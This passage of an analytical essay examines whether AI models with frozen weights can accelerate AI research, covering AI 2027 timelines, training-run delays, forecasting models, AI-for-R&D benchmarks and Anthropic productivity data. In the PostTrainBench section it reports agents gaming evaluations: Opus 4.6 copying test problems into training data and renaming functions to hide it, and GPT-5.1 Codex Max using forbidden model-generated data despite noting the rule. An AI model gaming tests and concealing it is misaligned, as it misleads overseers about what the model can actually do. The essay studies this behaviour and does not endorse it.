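| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

### One shared model or many separate learners

Daily retraining differs from learning on the job, so it does not answer the frozen-skill objection. Suppose a thousand copies of Agent-2 spend Monday on a thousand different experiments. OpenBrain trains on the pooled results overnight and gives every copy the same new weights on Tuesday. All the copies are now slightly better at research in general. But the copy that spent Monday on a troublesome data filter is no more familiar with that filter than the other copies are, except through its notes. A human researcher would have become more familiar with it by doing the work, and the objection is that models lack this kind of learning.

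In a 2025 exchange with Dwarkesh Patel, who expected continual learning to take longer, Kokotajlo said that *AI 2027* depicts a gradual transition from periodic fine-tuning to full online learning. The company in the scenario at first adds a round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. He called this a "janky unprincipled solution" that is replaced by something more elegant around the middle of 2027.

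He also thought that the acceleration would help to produce continual learning. Once AI has taken over the coding, algorithmic progress speeds up, so an invention that might be expected in 2032 could arrive within months. If that is right, a lack of continual learning in 2026 is only weak evidence against an explosion in 2027, but the early acceleration has to happen without continual learning.

Alexander made a similar point about sample efficiency, which he called data efficiency. He said that it comes later, as a result of the intelligence explosion, and that the early gains come partly from better planning and faster thinking. In the story, models begin 2027 about as data-efficient as those of 2025 and surpass humans on this measure only towards the end of the year. Even Agent-4 needs roughly 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain. One reader suggested that the main question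 was whether such inefficient learners could design successors that learn efficiently, and was inclined to think they could not.

The scenario includes something close to separate learners, but they learn through memory. Some of Agent-3's memory banks serve all the agents that work for one person, one company or one kind of job. An agent working on the data filter could therefore build up lasting knowledge of it while its weights stayed fixed. If only changing weights can hold deep understanding, as Byrnes thinks, the assumption that memory banks can hold such knowledge is more questionable than the daily updates. But Agent-2 triples the pace of research before these memory banks exist.

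### Taking the daily updates out

Every day, OpenBrain trains the model and puts the new weights to work on research, but a company could separate these two steps. During a reinforcement learning run, the weights change thousands of times, whether or not anyone uses the versions in between. A company could train Agent-2 without a break and still switch its research to a new version only once a month or once every three months. Distillation could continue on the training machines in the meantime. The only drawback would be that the models doing the research were somewhat out of date.

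This change would not affect the first speed-up in 2027. Agent-2 triples the pace of research as soon as it appears because of the skill it gained in training, and it would keep that skill if OpenBrain froze it in January. Daily updates presumably make it somewhat better by March. But even if they caused the whole rise from a threefold to a fourfold speed-up, a frozen Agent-2 would need only about ten extra days to do the research behind the March breakthroughs.

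The larger speed-ups do depend on new weights, and most of the acceleration comes from replacing Agent-2 with better models. If the speed-up grows by a steady percentage between the dates in the table, OpenBrain makes about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress in the eight months from Agent-2 to Agent-4. If OpenBrain kept using a frozen Agent-2 instead, the same research would take 32 months.

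How often OpenBrain replaces its models matters less. The next table assumes that a model's speed-up depends only on how much research OpenBrain had done before training it, and gives the time from January 2027 until OpenBrain has a model as useful as Agent-4. In the middle column, each new model uses everything found up to the handover. In the right-hand column, training takes a full cycle and can use only what OpenBrain knew when the run began. AI Futures Project did not make these calculations, but the speed-ups come from its story.

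| Time between handovers | Everything found so far goes in | Training takes a full cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 8 months (September 2027) | 8 months (September 2027) |
| One month | 10 months (November 2027) | 13 months (February 2028) |
| Three months | 12 months (January 2028) | 21 months (October 2028) |

Agent-4 arrives two to five months late with monthly handovers and four to thirteen months late with three-month handovers. The upper figures slightly overstate the delay, since in both cases the model one cycle earlier already gives a 47-fold speed-up. Davidson's spreadsheet for Forethought gives a comparable result of ten months instead of five when the first training run lasts 30 days.

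Every step in the story could still happen, but not on its timetable for the summer of 2027. In September, a company with three-month cycles would be using a model that speeds up research about ninefold at best, compared with 50-fold in the story. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind at that point, so OpenBrain would lose its lead if it chose three-month cycles and DeepCent did not.

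These figures are rough. They omit the memory banks, tools and scaffolds that can help a frozen model mid-cycle, and the extra chips that OpenBrain would have bought by the later dates. Both would shorten the delays. But the calculation also assumes the story's speed-ups. If a model learns things from daily work that it cannot learn from practice tasks, slower handovers would also make each new model worse, which would lengthen the delays.

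The story includes a rough test of how much continuous training matters. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, so DeepCent gets a single snapshot and none of OpenBrain's later updates. By August, after some post-training of its own, DeepCent has a tenfold speed-up while OpenBrain has a 25-fold one. AI Futures Project attributes the gap mainly to DeepCent's shortage of chips. It evidently did not expect missing half a year of daily updates to cripple a company that could post-train the model itself and had spies reporting on its successors.

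### The base model that never changes

Pretraining is a more serious difficulty. Only eight months separate Agent-2 from Agent-4, so OpenBrain could not pretrain Agent-3 and Agent-4 from scratch in successive 150-day runs. The problem doesn't arise in the story because Agent-4 has the same pretraining as Agent-3, and all the improvement between them comes from post-training.

This is consistent, but it means that OpenBrain makes more than seven years' worth of algorithmic progress by human researchers' standards between March and September, yet its best model still rests on pretraining done before any of that progress. Better architectures and pretraining methods would normally account for a good part of it, so either nearly all of the discoveries concern post-training or OpenBrain is leaving a lot of improvement unused.

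By late summer, pretraining might no longer cause a long wait. AI Futures Project explains a speed-up with the example of a training cost that halves every year. At that rate, seven years of progress would cut a 150-day run to little more than a day, if the run could shrink that far. In June, the same run would still take about seven weeks. The wait for pretraining would therefore slow progress most in the spring, when research has begun to accelerate but training is not yet much faster.

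OpenBrain will also need fast pretraining soon after September. Agent-5, the planned successor to Agent-4, has a substantially different architecture, and the story has an AI far better than any human researcher by November. A training run of several months would finish too late for that date.

### What can be learned from a story

Detailed scenarios are useful because they allow checks like these. Their dates can conflict with the length of a three-month training run, which exposes an easily missed assumption. A claim such as "AI will soon speed up AI research" is too vague to check this way.

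A consistent story may still be unlikely, because each added detail lowers the chance that everything will happen as written. The speed-ups in *AI 2027* are informed guesses, and AI Futures Project calls the scenario one of many possible futures. In November 2025 it added a note that the writers had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

According to the forecast, the changes it describes for 2027 could also plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. At the fastest, they would take about ten weeks, which is too short for even one three-month cycle.

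In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% of the forecast pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. At the revised pace, the eight months from Agent-2 to Agent-4 would become nearly eleven. This comparison covers only the period before daily updates begin in the scenario, so it cannot test that part of the forecast.

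### A forecasting model without training runs

AI Futures Project also forecasts with equations. *AI 2027* rested on a simple calculation. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then adjusted for the speed-up from AI. The group replaced this with a more detailed simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

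The newer model has three stages. AI first takes over all coding, then becomes as good as the best humans at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. After that, it improves itself without human researchers. The model's core growth equation is the same kind that Chan and colleagues use, but it replaces research labour with research taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. Taste depends on "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by software efficiency.

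In the December 2025 version, this feedback was immediate, as it is in most growth models, so an algorithm the company discovered on Monday improved the AI's research taste the same day. One of the modellers raised this problem in a discussion of that version, saying that software efficiency at the start of a training run is probably what matters, but the equations did not yet reflect this. They had no training delay and no variable for learning in use.

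Assuming daily updates is nearly the same as assuming immediate feedback, so the omission hardly matters for a company like OpenBrain. For a company whose training runs take three months, how much it matters depends on how fast progress would otherwise be. Suppose AI's contribution to research speed doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, which is roughly what the older *AI 2027* calculation implied. The third doubling would then take about 2.9 months, slightly less than a single training run.

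With Eli Lifland's median settings in the newer model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if better taste alone drives it. The doublings then take about six, seven and nine months, and so on, so the wait for training matters less each time. In 38% of the simulations, however, taste alone made the doublings speed up. Leaving out the training delay should have distorted these runs the most.

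In August 2026, AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to explicitly simulate the leading company's training run, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group acknowledges in a footnote that until recently it had not accounted for the time needed to retrain AI models with new algorithms. The change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, as the six-month example would suggest. AI Futures Project says the idea came from its work on a plan for slowing AI development.

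Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts with this update, took the omission as a sign that there might be others, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between AI that can do all of the coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. This correction is crude but sensible, because a simulation with few stages will usually be too fast if the real process has many stages that must happen in order.

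Accounting for retraining has changed the forecasts less than other corrections have. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* calculation had, largely because the older version overestimated how much partly capable AI would speed up research. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For anyone using these forecasts, the speed-up estimates are therefore a bigger concern than the length of training runs.

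The equations still leave continual learning to the forecasters' judgement. In December 2025, Kokotajlo named it and data efficiency as the two limits of current AI that seemed especially plausible to him, though he wasn't sure that AI research needed either one. He thought companies might make up for the lack of continual learning with very large stores of files, regular weight updates and quick training on new practice tasks. This is a version of the argument that successive generations can make up for models not learning in use, with less time between updates. If he is wrong, nothing in the model's equations would slow its forecast.

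### The forecast of November 2026

The group's newest forecast is its most aggressive since *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They infer that AI is speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold, which would put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

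This is modest evidence that the early part of an acceleration does not need daily updates. Anthropic's public releases in 2026 were at least about ten weeks apart. Its own researchers may get new models more often than that, so the evidence would be stronger if the company published those dates.

Some of Lifland and colleagues' forecasting methods extend recent trends, such as those in research taste or in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do. Their summary of these methods mentions neither training delay nor learning in use. This omission matters less than it did in the simulation, because the trends come from companies that had to retrain their models, so the data already include the usual delays. The trends could still mislead if research sped up and training did not, since training would then take up a growing part of each cycle.

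The second method keeps the existing AI Futures Model and its settings, but discards every simulated history that does not match METR's estimate. The model therefore still includes the training run that the group added in August. But the remaining histories are ones in which AI is already speeding up progress far more than expected. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. Progress may really be that fast, or the model or METR's estimate may be wrong.

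The median date for the superhuman researcher in the filtered histories is February 2027, about three months after the forecast. That leaves time for one more model at Anthropic's recent rate of release. Three months is too short for a pretraining run of four and a half months, so any new base model in use by February must have started training by early October 2026.

A second condition, that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May 2026, pushes the forecast later. Most of the simple trends then point to the second half of 2027, and one points to mid-2028. A date in December 2027 would leave time for four three-month cycles, or for two pretraining runs of four and a half months plus some time for post-training and tests. The forecast for 2027 therefore doesn't require daily retraining, but the February date requires most of the necessary pretraining improvements to have been found already.

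## Experiments in which AI systems improve training methods

The forecasts for 2027 assume that AI models already help improve AI training. Controlled experiments can test this, though most cover only one step of the loop, such as finding an improvement, training a model or choosing the next experiment. The model doing the research usually has fixed weights, so these experiments also test the frozen-skill objection fairly directly.

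### Faster code for training Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, provides a small example of the complete loop. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

- It takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
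- A language model proposes a change to the code.
- The scoring function runs the new program.
- If the program looks promising, AlphaEvolve adds it to the database.

The language models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced ideas quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. Their weights did not change during the search. Progress accumulated in the database, so each new attempt could start from the best earlier ones. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time, results got clearly worse on both of the mathematical problems they tried. One improved program for finding ways to multiply matrices was the result of 15 successive changes. Models with fixed weights can therefore build on their own earlier work, at least when that work is code with a score attached.

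Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that performs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix and many details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than it was with the rule designed by experts, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

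These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. On a run of four and a half months, a saving of 1% is less than a day and a half, and it would take about 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. The saving in labour was much larger. AlphaEvolve did in days what would have taken engineers several months, according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

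Gemini models therefore improved the training of Gemini models, and Google used the improvement in its real training runs. However, the new rule only makes the same calculations faster, so it makes the next Gemini a better researcher only if Google uses the saved time for something useful, such as more training. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that the feedback took months. They also found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, so a stronger Gemini could in turn help it find better improvements. They did not measure how much the 1% saving improved AlphaEvolve itself.

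AlphaEvolve also discovered a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres without any retraining. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to design its next AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code had probably received less expert attention than Gemini's, leaving more waste to remove.

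Meta uses a similar system to write kernels for its recommendation models. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that these kernels run 1.2 to 17 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and take hours to develop instead of weeks. PyTorch is an easier baseline than the expert-designed rule that AlphaEvolve beat, and Meta's kernels were only competitive with expert code. The system could also write kernels for Meta's own chips, whose designs were missing from the language models' training data, because it gave the models the necessary facts from a written knowledge base. This result is more relevant to the frozen-skill objection, since it shows a model applying technical information it had not seen in training. It is still a much smaller feat than mastering a new science from a textbook, which Byrnes thinks a frozen model could not do.

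The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied a similar approach to model training. In his *autoresearch* project (2026), AI agents run experiments on how to train nanochat, a small chat model, using a single chip. Their results are harder to interpret than a kernel's running time, because gains in small models may not carry over to large ones.

### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a more open-ended task. Each agent had ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to raise a small base model's score on a given test. It had internet access, and had to find its own data and write its own training code. The study used four base models, each with roughly 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests in areas from competition mathematics to medical advice. The agent's own weights stayed fixed while it trained the smaller model.

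In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a version of Google's Gemma 3 to write short programs. It collected about 203,000 examples and started training, but the run timed out after almost six hours with only 38% of the work done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed a missing file and used most of the remaining time for a slightly larger run. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the agent's use of Claude cost $4.62. The agent learned from its mistake within the session, though a person might have noticed sooner that the first run was too long.

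The next table gives average scores from March 2026 across all the tests. The average gives extra weight to tests where professional post-training helps least.

| Who did the post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Nobody, but the prompt included a few examples | 18.1% |
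| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The small models' own developers | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions. But putting a few examples in the prompt would have closed 24% of it without any training, because base models often fail by giving answers in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by fixing the format. They thought going much further would probably require reinforcement learning, learning from a more capable model, or new methods.

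AI agents sometimes beat professional developers on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89% at calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's version. The agent could concentrate on one test, whereas Google used far more computation and had to produce a model that was good at many things. The agent also repeatedly trained on the answers to this test, which the test's publishers had confusingly labelled as training data. An AI judge checks for cheating and gives runs it catches the untrained model's score, so the 89% run presumably passed, but the judge can make mistakes.

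The agents chose conservative methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it most, in a third of its tasks. The agents put most of their effort into improving data and settings. Much of post-training consists of this kind of work, so a company could still benefit from it, but it is weak evidence that the agents could invent a better way to train.

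PostTrainBench is also easier than building a successor in that the agent is far more capable than the model it trains, so it can write examples that the smaller model couldn't have produced. Generation 1 doesn't have this advantage when it trains generation 2, which is supposed to be better than generation 1.

Rank and colleagues audited the newer agents for cheating and found 23 violations, 12 of them in 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. If one generation raises its successor's test scores this way, the company may start using a worse AI researcher while believing it is better.

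In another violation, GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training data with OpenAI's models at about the seventh hour, after several failed attempts. It had noted after two and a half hours that the rules did not allow this, but Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably since dropped out of its context. More time didn't reliably help the agents. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and agents with a 20-hour limit often stopped well before the tenth hour.

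These agents are now several versions old, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) tests newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 28 combinations of base model and test. Other researchers have improved results by organising the agent's work better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems, including DataMaster, which shares useful data between attempts and records lessons in a common memory.

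RSI-Dojo changes the agent's weights. It creates many post-training tasks, records how agents carry them out, and trains a model on the records. The successive-generation reply depends on roughly this kind of training taking place between generations.

### Choosing experiments and fixing known faults

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently AI models use experiments, separately from their ability to write code. In its eight AI research tasks, the model under test chooses the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a second AI, the same one for every model, writes the code and reports the results. Models are compared by how much computation their experiments need, run one after another, to reach a given score. If a model needs ten hours of computing to match what a human expert achieved with twenty, it has twice the expert's "experimental taste".

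Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt at each task. The model was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably better than the best of about three experts per task, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is the best experimental evidence that each generation of models chooses experiments better than the last, though it does not show how much earlier models contributed to the improvement. The trend in final scores shows no similar break. Newer models may be reaching good solutions much sooner without finding correspondingly better ones.

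This result bears on the worry that a shortage of chips will hold back an intelligence explosion. If a model needs less than half as much computation for its experiments, the company can do more than twice as much experimental work on the same chips. Suppose computing power accounts for two thirds of research output, as in the middle case discussed earlier. A model 2.3 times as efficient in all of a company's experiments would then make research about 1.7 times as fast. TasteVal doesn't show that the advantage extends to all of those experiments, since the most expensive ones are much larger and harder to repeat.

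Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every researcher a fixed problem. Their definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but TasteVal tests only the last two. A model that is excellent at designing and interpreting experiments could still use a year of computing power on an unimportant problem.

Safety research has produced a similar result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, not in themselves. The behaviours included deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

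Comparing the best of many AI attempts with human ideas favours the AI, but the comparison is fair when a reliable test can identify the best attempt, since a company would also try many methods and keep the one that worked. However, the agents had a considerable advantage because people had already identified each fault and found a way to measure it. On a new model, noticing the fault might be the hardest part.

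### Judging research without a score

AI models do much worse when nobody can quickly measure whether an idea is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers to rate them. They then asked AI models which proposal a researcher had preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, while other researchers' ratings matched that preference in an estimated 77% of cases.

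On 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 correct answers, when guessing would give 46. All the other models' scores could easily have come from chance. Some of the errors had simple causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

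The human figure of 77% applies only to pairs where a researcher was very confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague and rated one at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Before any discussion, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so TASTE tests whether a model shares experienced researchers' opinions, which could be wrong.

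One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the human raters had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models also used few tokens and apparently had no web search. Fable 5's accuracy did rise with more thinking, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. But newer models did no better in Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, published in November 2026. Two scored near chance and Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below 50% may be bad luck.

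This contrasts sharply with TasteVal, where models' efficiency doubled every three months. Noise in the TASTE test may explain part of the difference. Developers may also have much less to train on when the only evidence is a disputed opinion, which would fit the earlier doubt about whether successive generations can pass on skills that nobody can test.

Models can do better when a judgement has a definite answer than when they must predict a preference, as in TASTE. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would perform better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

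Tests of how well AI models propose new research are less encouraging. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, and compared these with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions to the researchers but fell far behind them in their concrete approaches.

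The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because researchers writing in 2026 could react to results that came out during the year. A frozen model in use would have the same disadvantage, though, unless someone put those results in its context. The comparison is also unfair because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

The same division appears outside AI research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models could design better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

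Models also still fail at some technical work. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Debugging means finding out why an experiment went wrong, and the cause may be in the data, the code or the idea itself. A model that writes thousands of experiments but can't always explain their failures will still need people's help, and may discard good ideas because the code that tested them had bugs.

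### An experiment on the whole loop

These experiments show that frozen models can find improvements to training when they can measure success. None of the experiments follows the improvements through several generations of models. Improvements that work separately may help less when combined. For example, two data filters that each save 10% of the training time may save only 10% together if they remove the same bad documents. Later improvements may also be harder to find, and a better-trained model may not be better at research.

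A test of the whole loop would let each new model take over the research from the one before. It could start from an openly available base model good enough to run useful experiments. A model cheap enough to pretrain repeatedly would probably be too weak to do the research, so the first version should repeat only the post-training.

In each cycle, the model doing the research would stay frozen and would get the same amount of computation for its own thinking, its experiments and the final training run. It could change the training code, the data and the practice tasks. At the end of the cycle, the resulting recipe would train a new model from the original base model. The test would need three groups:

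- **Succession:** each new model takes over the research.
- **Fixed researcher:** the first model does the research in every cycle. It keeps all the code, data and notes from earlier cycles, but the models it trains never do any research.
- **No research:** the original recipe trains a new model each time, to show how much results vary by chance.

The first two groups differ only in which model does the research, so the gap between them measures the feedback that an intelligence explosion depends on. The original model does the research in both groups during the first cycle, so no gap can appear until the second. Seeing whether the gap kept growing would take about five cycles.

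The next table uses invented numbers to show how training efficiency might change relative to the start. With a fixed researcher, the first cycle improves efficiency by 20%, and each later gain is a fifth smaller than the last because the easy improvements have already been made.

| After cycle | Fixed researcher | Succession with steady gains | Succession with rising gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
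| 2 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2.07 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 2.49 | 3.65 |

If gains hold steady at 20%, better researchers are exactly making up for ideas getting harder to find. Progress accelerates if gains rise, because the better researchers are then more than making up for it. If successive models did no better than the fixed researcher, frozen models could still improve training, but those improvements would not produce better researchers and the loop would fade.

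Each group would need more than one line of models, because Opus 4.6's average score in PostTrainBench varied by about 8% from run to run, and small differences could grow over several cycles. If lines in the same group typically ended up about 15% apart, five lines per group would probably be enough to distinguish a final efficiency of 1.87 from one of 2.49.

The researchers running the experiment would have to hide the final tests from the models, because agents in PostTrainBench often trained on the test answers. They would also have to block access to stronger models. Otherwise a line of models could improve by copying a better model's answers. That would help a company that is behind, but a company at the frontier has no better model to copy.

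Each generation should also attempt the same separate research tasks, starting from the same code. Otherwise, a later model might look like a better researcher only because it inherited better tools. Tasks like those in TasteVal would suit this because they measure how much computation a researcher needs.

A few additions would address other doubts about the loop. At the end, the researchers could train a much larger model with each group's recipe to see whether the gains persist. They could also remove the improvements one at a time to learn which ones add to the combined gain. Another group could use the same total computation in ten short cycles instead of five long ones, which would test how much cycle length matters. To test long-term judgement, people could choose the research direction for some lines and leave the choice to the models in others. This would resemble the randomised comparisons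 between humans and AI that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose.

Every generation in the test would share one base model, so progress might stop because of what that model never learned in pretraining. Finding no acceleration would therefore be stronger evidence against acceleration through repeated post-training than through full generations, which include new pretraining. Results from five cycles would also be weak evidence about what would happen by the fiftieth.

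Cost is another obstacle, though individual steps are cheap. A full PostTrainBench evaluation of Opus 4.6 costs at most about $1,600, including the chips. Post-training a model that can itself do research, five times in each of fifteen lines, would cost far more, so an AI company is most likely to run such a test. Companies already do something like the succession group whenever a new model takes over research from an old one. But they normally have no reason to keep the old model working alongside the new one on the same budget, so they don't learn how much of the next improvement they would have got with the old model.

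## Company records of AI-assisted progress

AI companies record how much of their research AI does and how quickly their models improve. If the feedback loop is strong, models built with more AI help should arrive sooner or improve more on their predecessors. Release dates are weak evidence of whether models are arriving sooner, because several of the versions released in quick succession in 2026 may share a base model. There is better evidence on how fast models improved.

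### How much of the work AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic has published detailed figures on its own use of AI. Before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged (approved and added to its shared codebase). By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, and the other rows come from *When AI builds itself*.

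| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | low single digits (early 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Research work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

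The last figure is the most relevant to the frozen-skill objection because it covers research as well as code. However, it measures how independently AI works, not the quality or speed of the research.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job, so it didn't save four years of work. The success rates are also imperfect evidence, because another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded.

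Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A second Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher did. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models because it uses only moments when the researcher made a mistake. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time. On these figures, researchers would have to go wrong more than two thirds of the time for Mythos Preview to propose the better step in over half of all cases.

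The largest gain was in the test where Claude speeds up code that trains a small model. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast eleven months later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how wasteful the starting code is and does not directly measure gains in real training runs. The 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training is a better guide to how much improvement remains in code that experts have already tuned.

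### From faster work to faster progress

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was four times as much, which the company thought somewhat too high. Such surveys are weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers about their own productivity.

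The code figures allow a rough check. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues from standard economic assumptions that if merged code rises eightfold, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. As an illustration, suppose that coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and everything else has two thirds. If coding output rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, total output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2).

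Even if output per person really rose fourfold, models would not improve four times as fast. Experiments still take time and chips, and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do little to speed up. The parts of a process that have not sped up also limit the speed of the whole, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If AI did 80% of a job instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old pace, the job would get done only five times as fast. Anthropic already faces this problem, as its engineers struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

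Estimates of the conversion rate differ widely. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress through researchers' productivity would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, about ten times what it had observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough, and he puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. The fourfold answer is no cause for alarm at Anthropic's conversion rate, but at Greenblatt's it would mean that overall progress had nearly doubled, which he found hard to believe at the time. Measuring how fast the models improved avoids the need for a conversion rate.

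### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR made that measurement between August and October 2026. It examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

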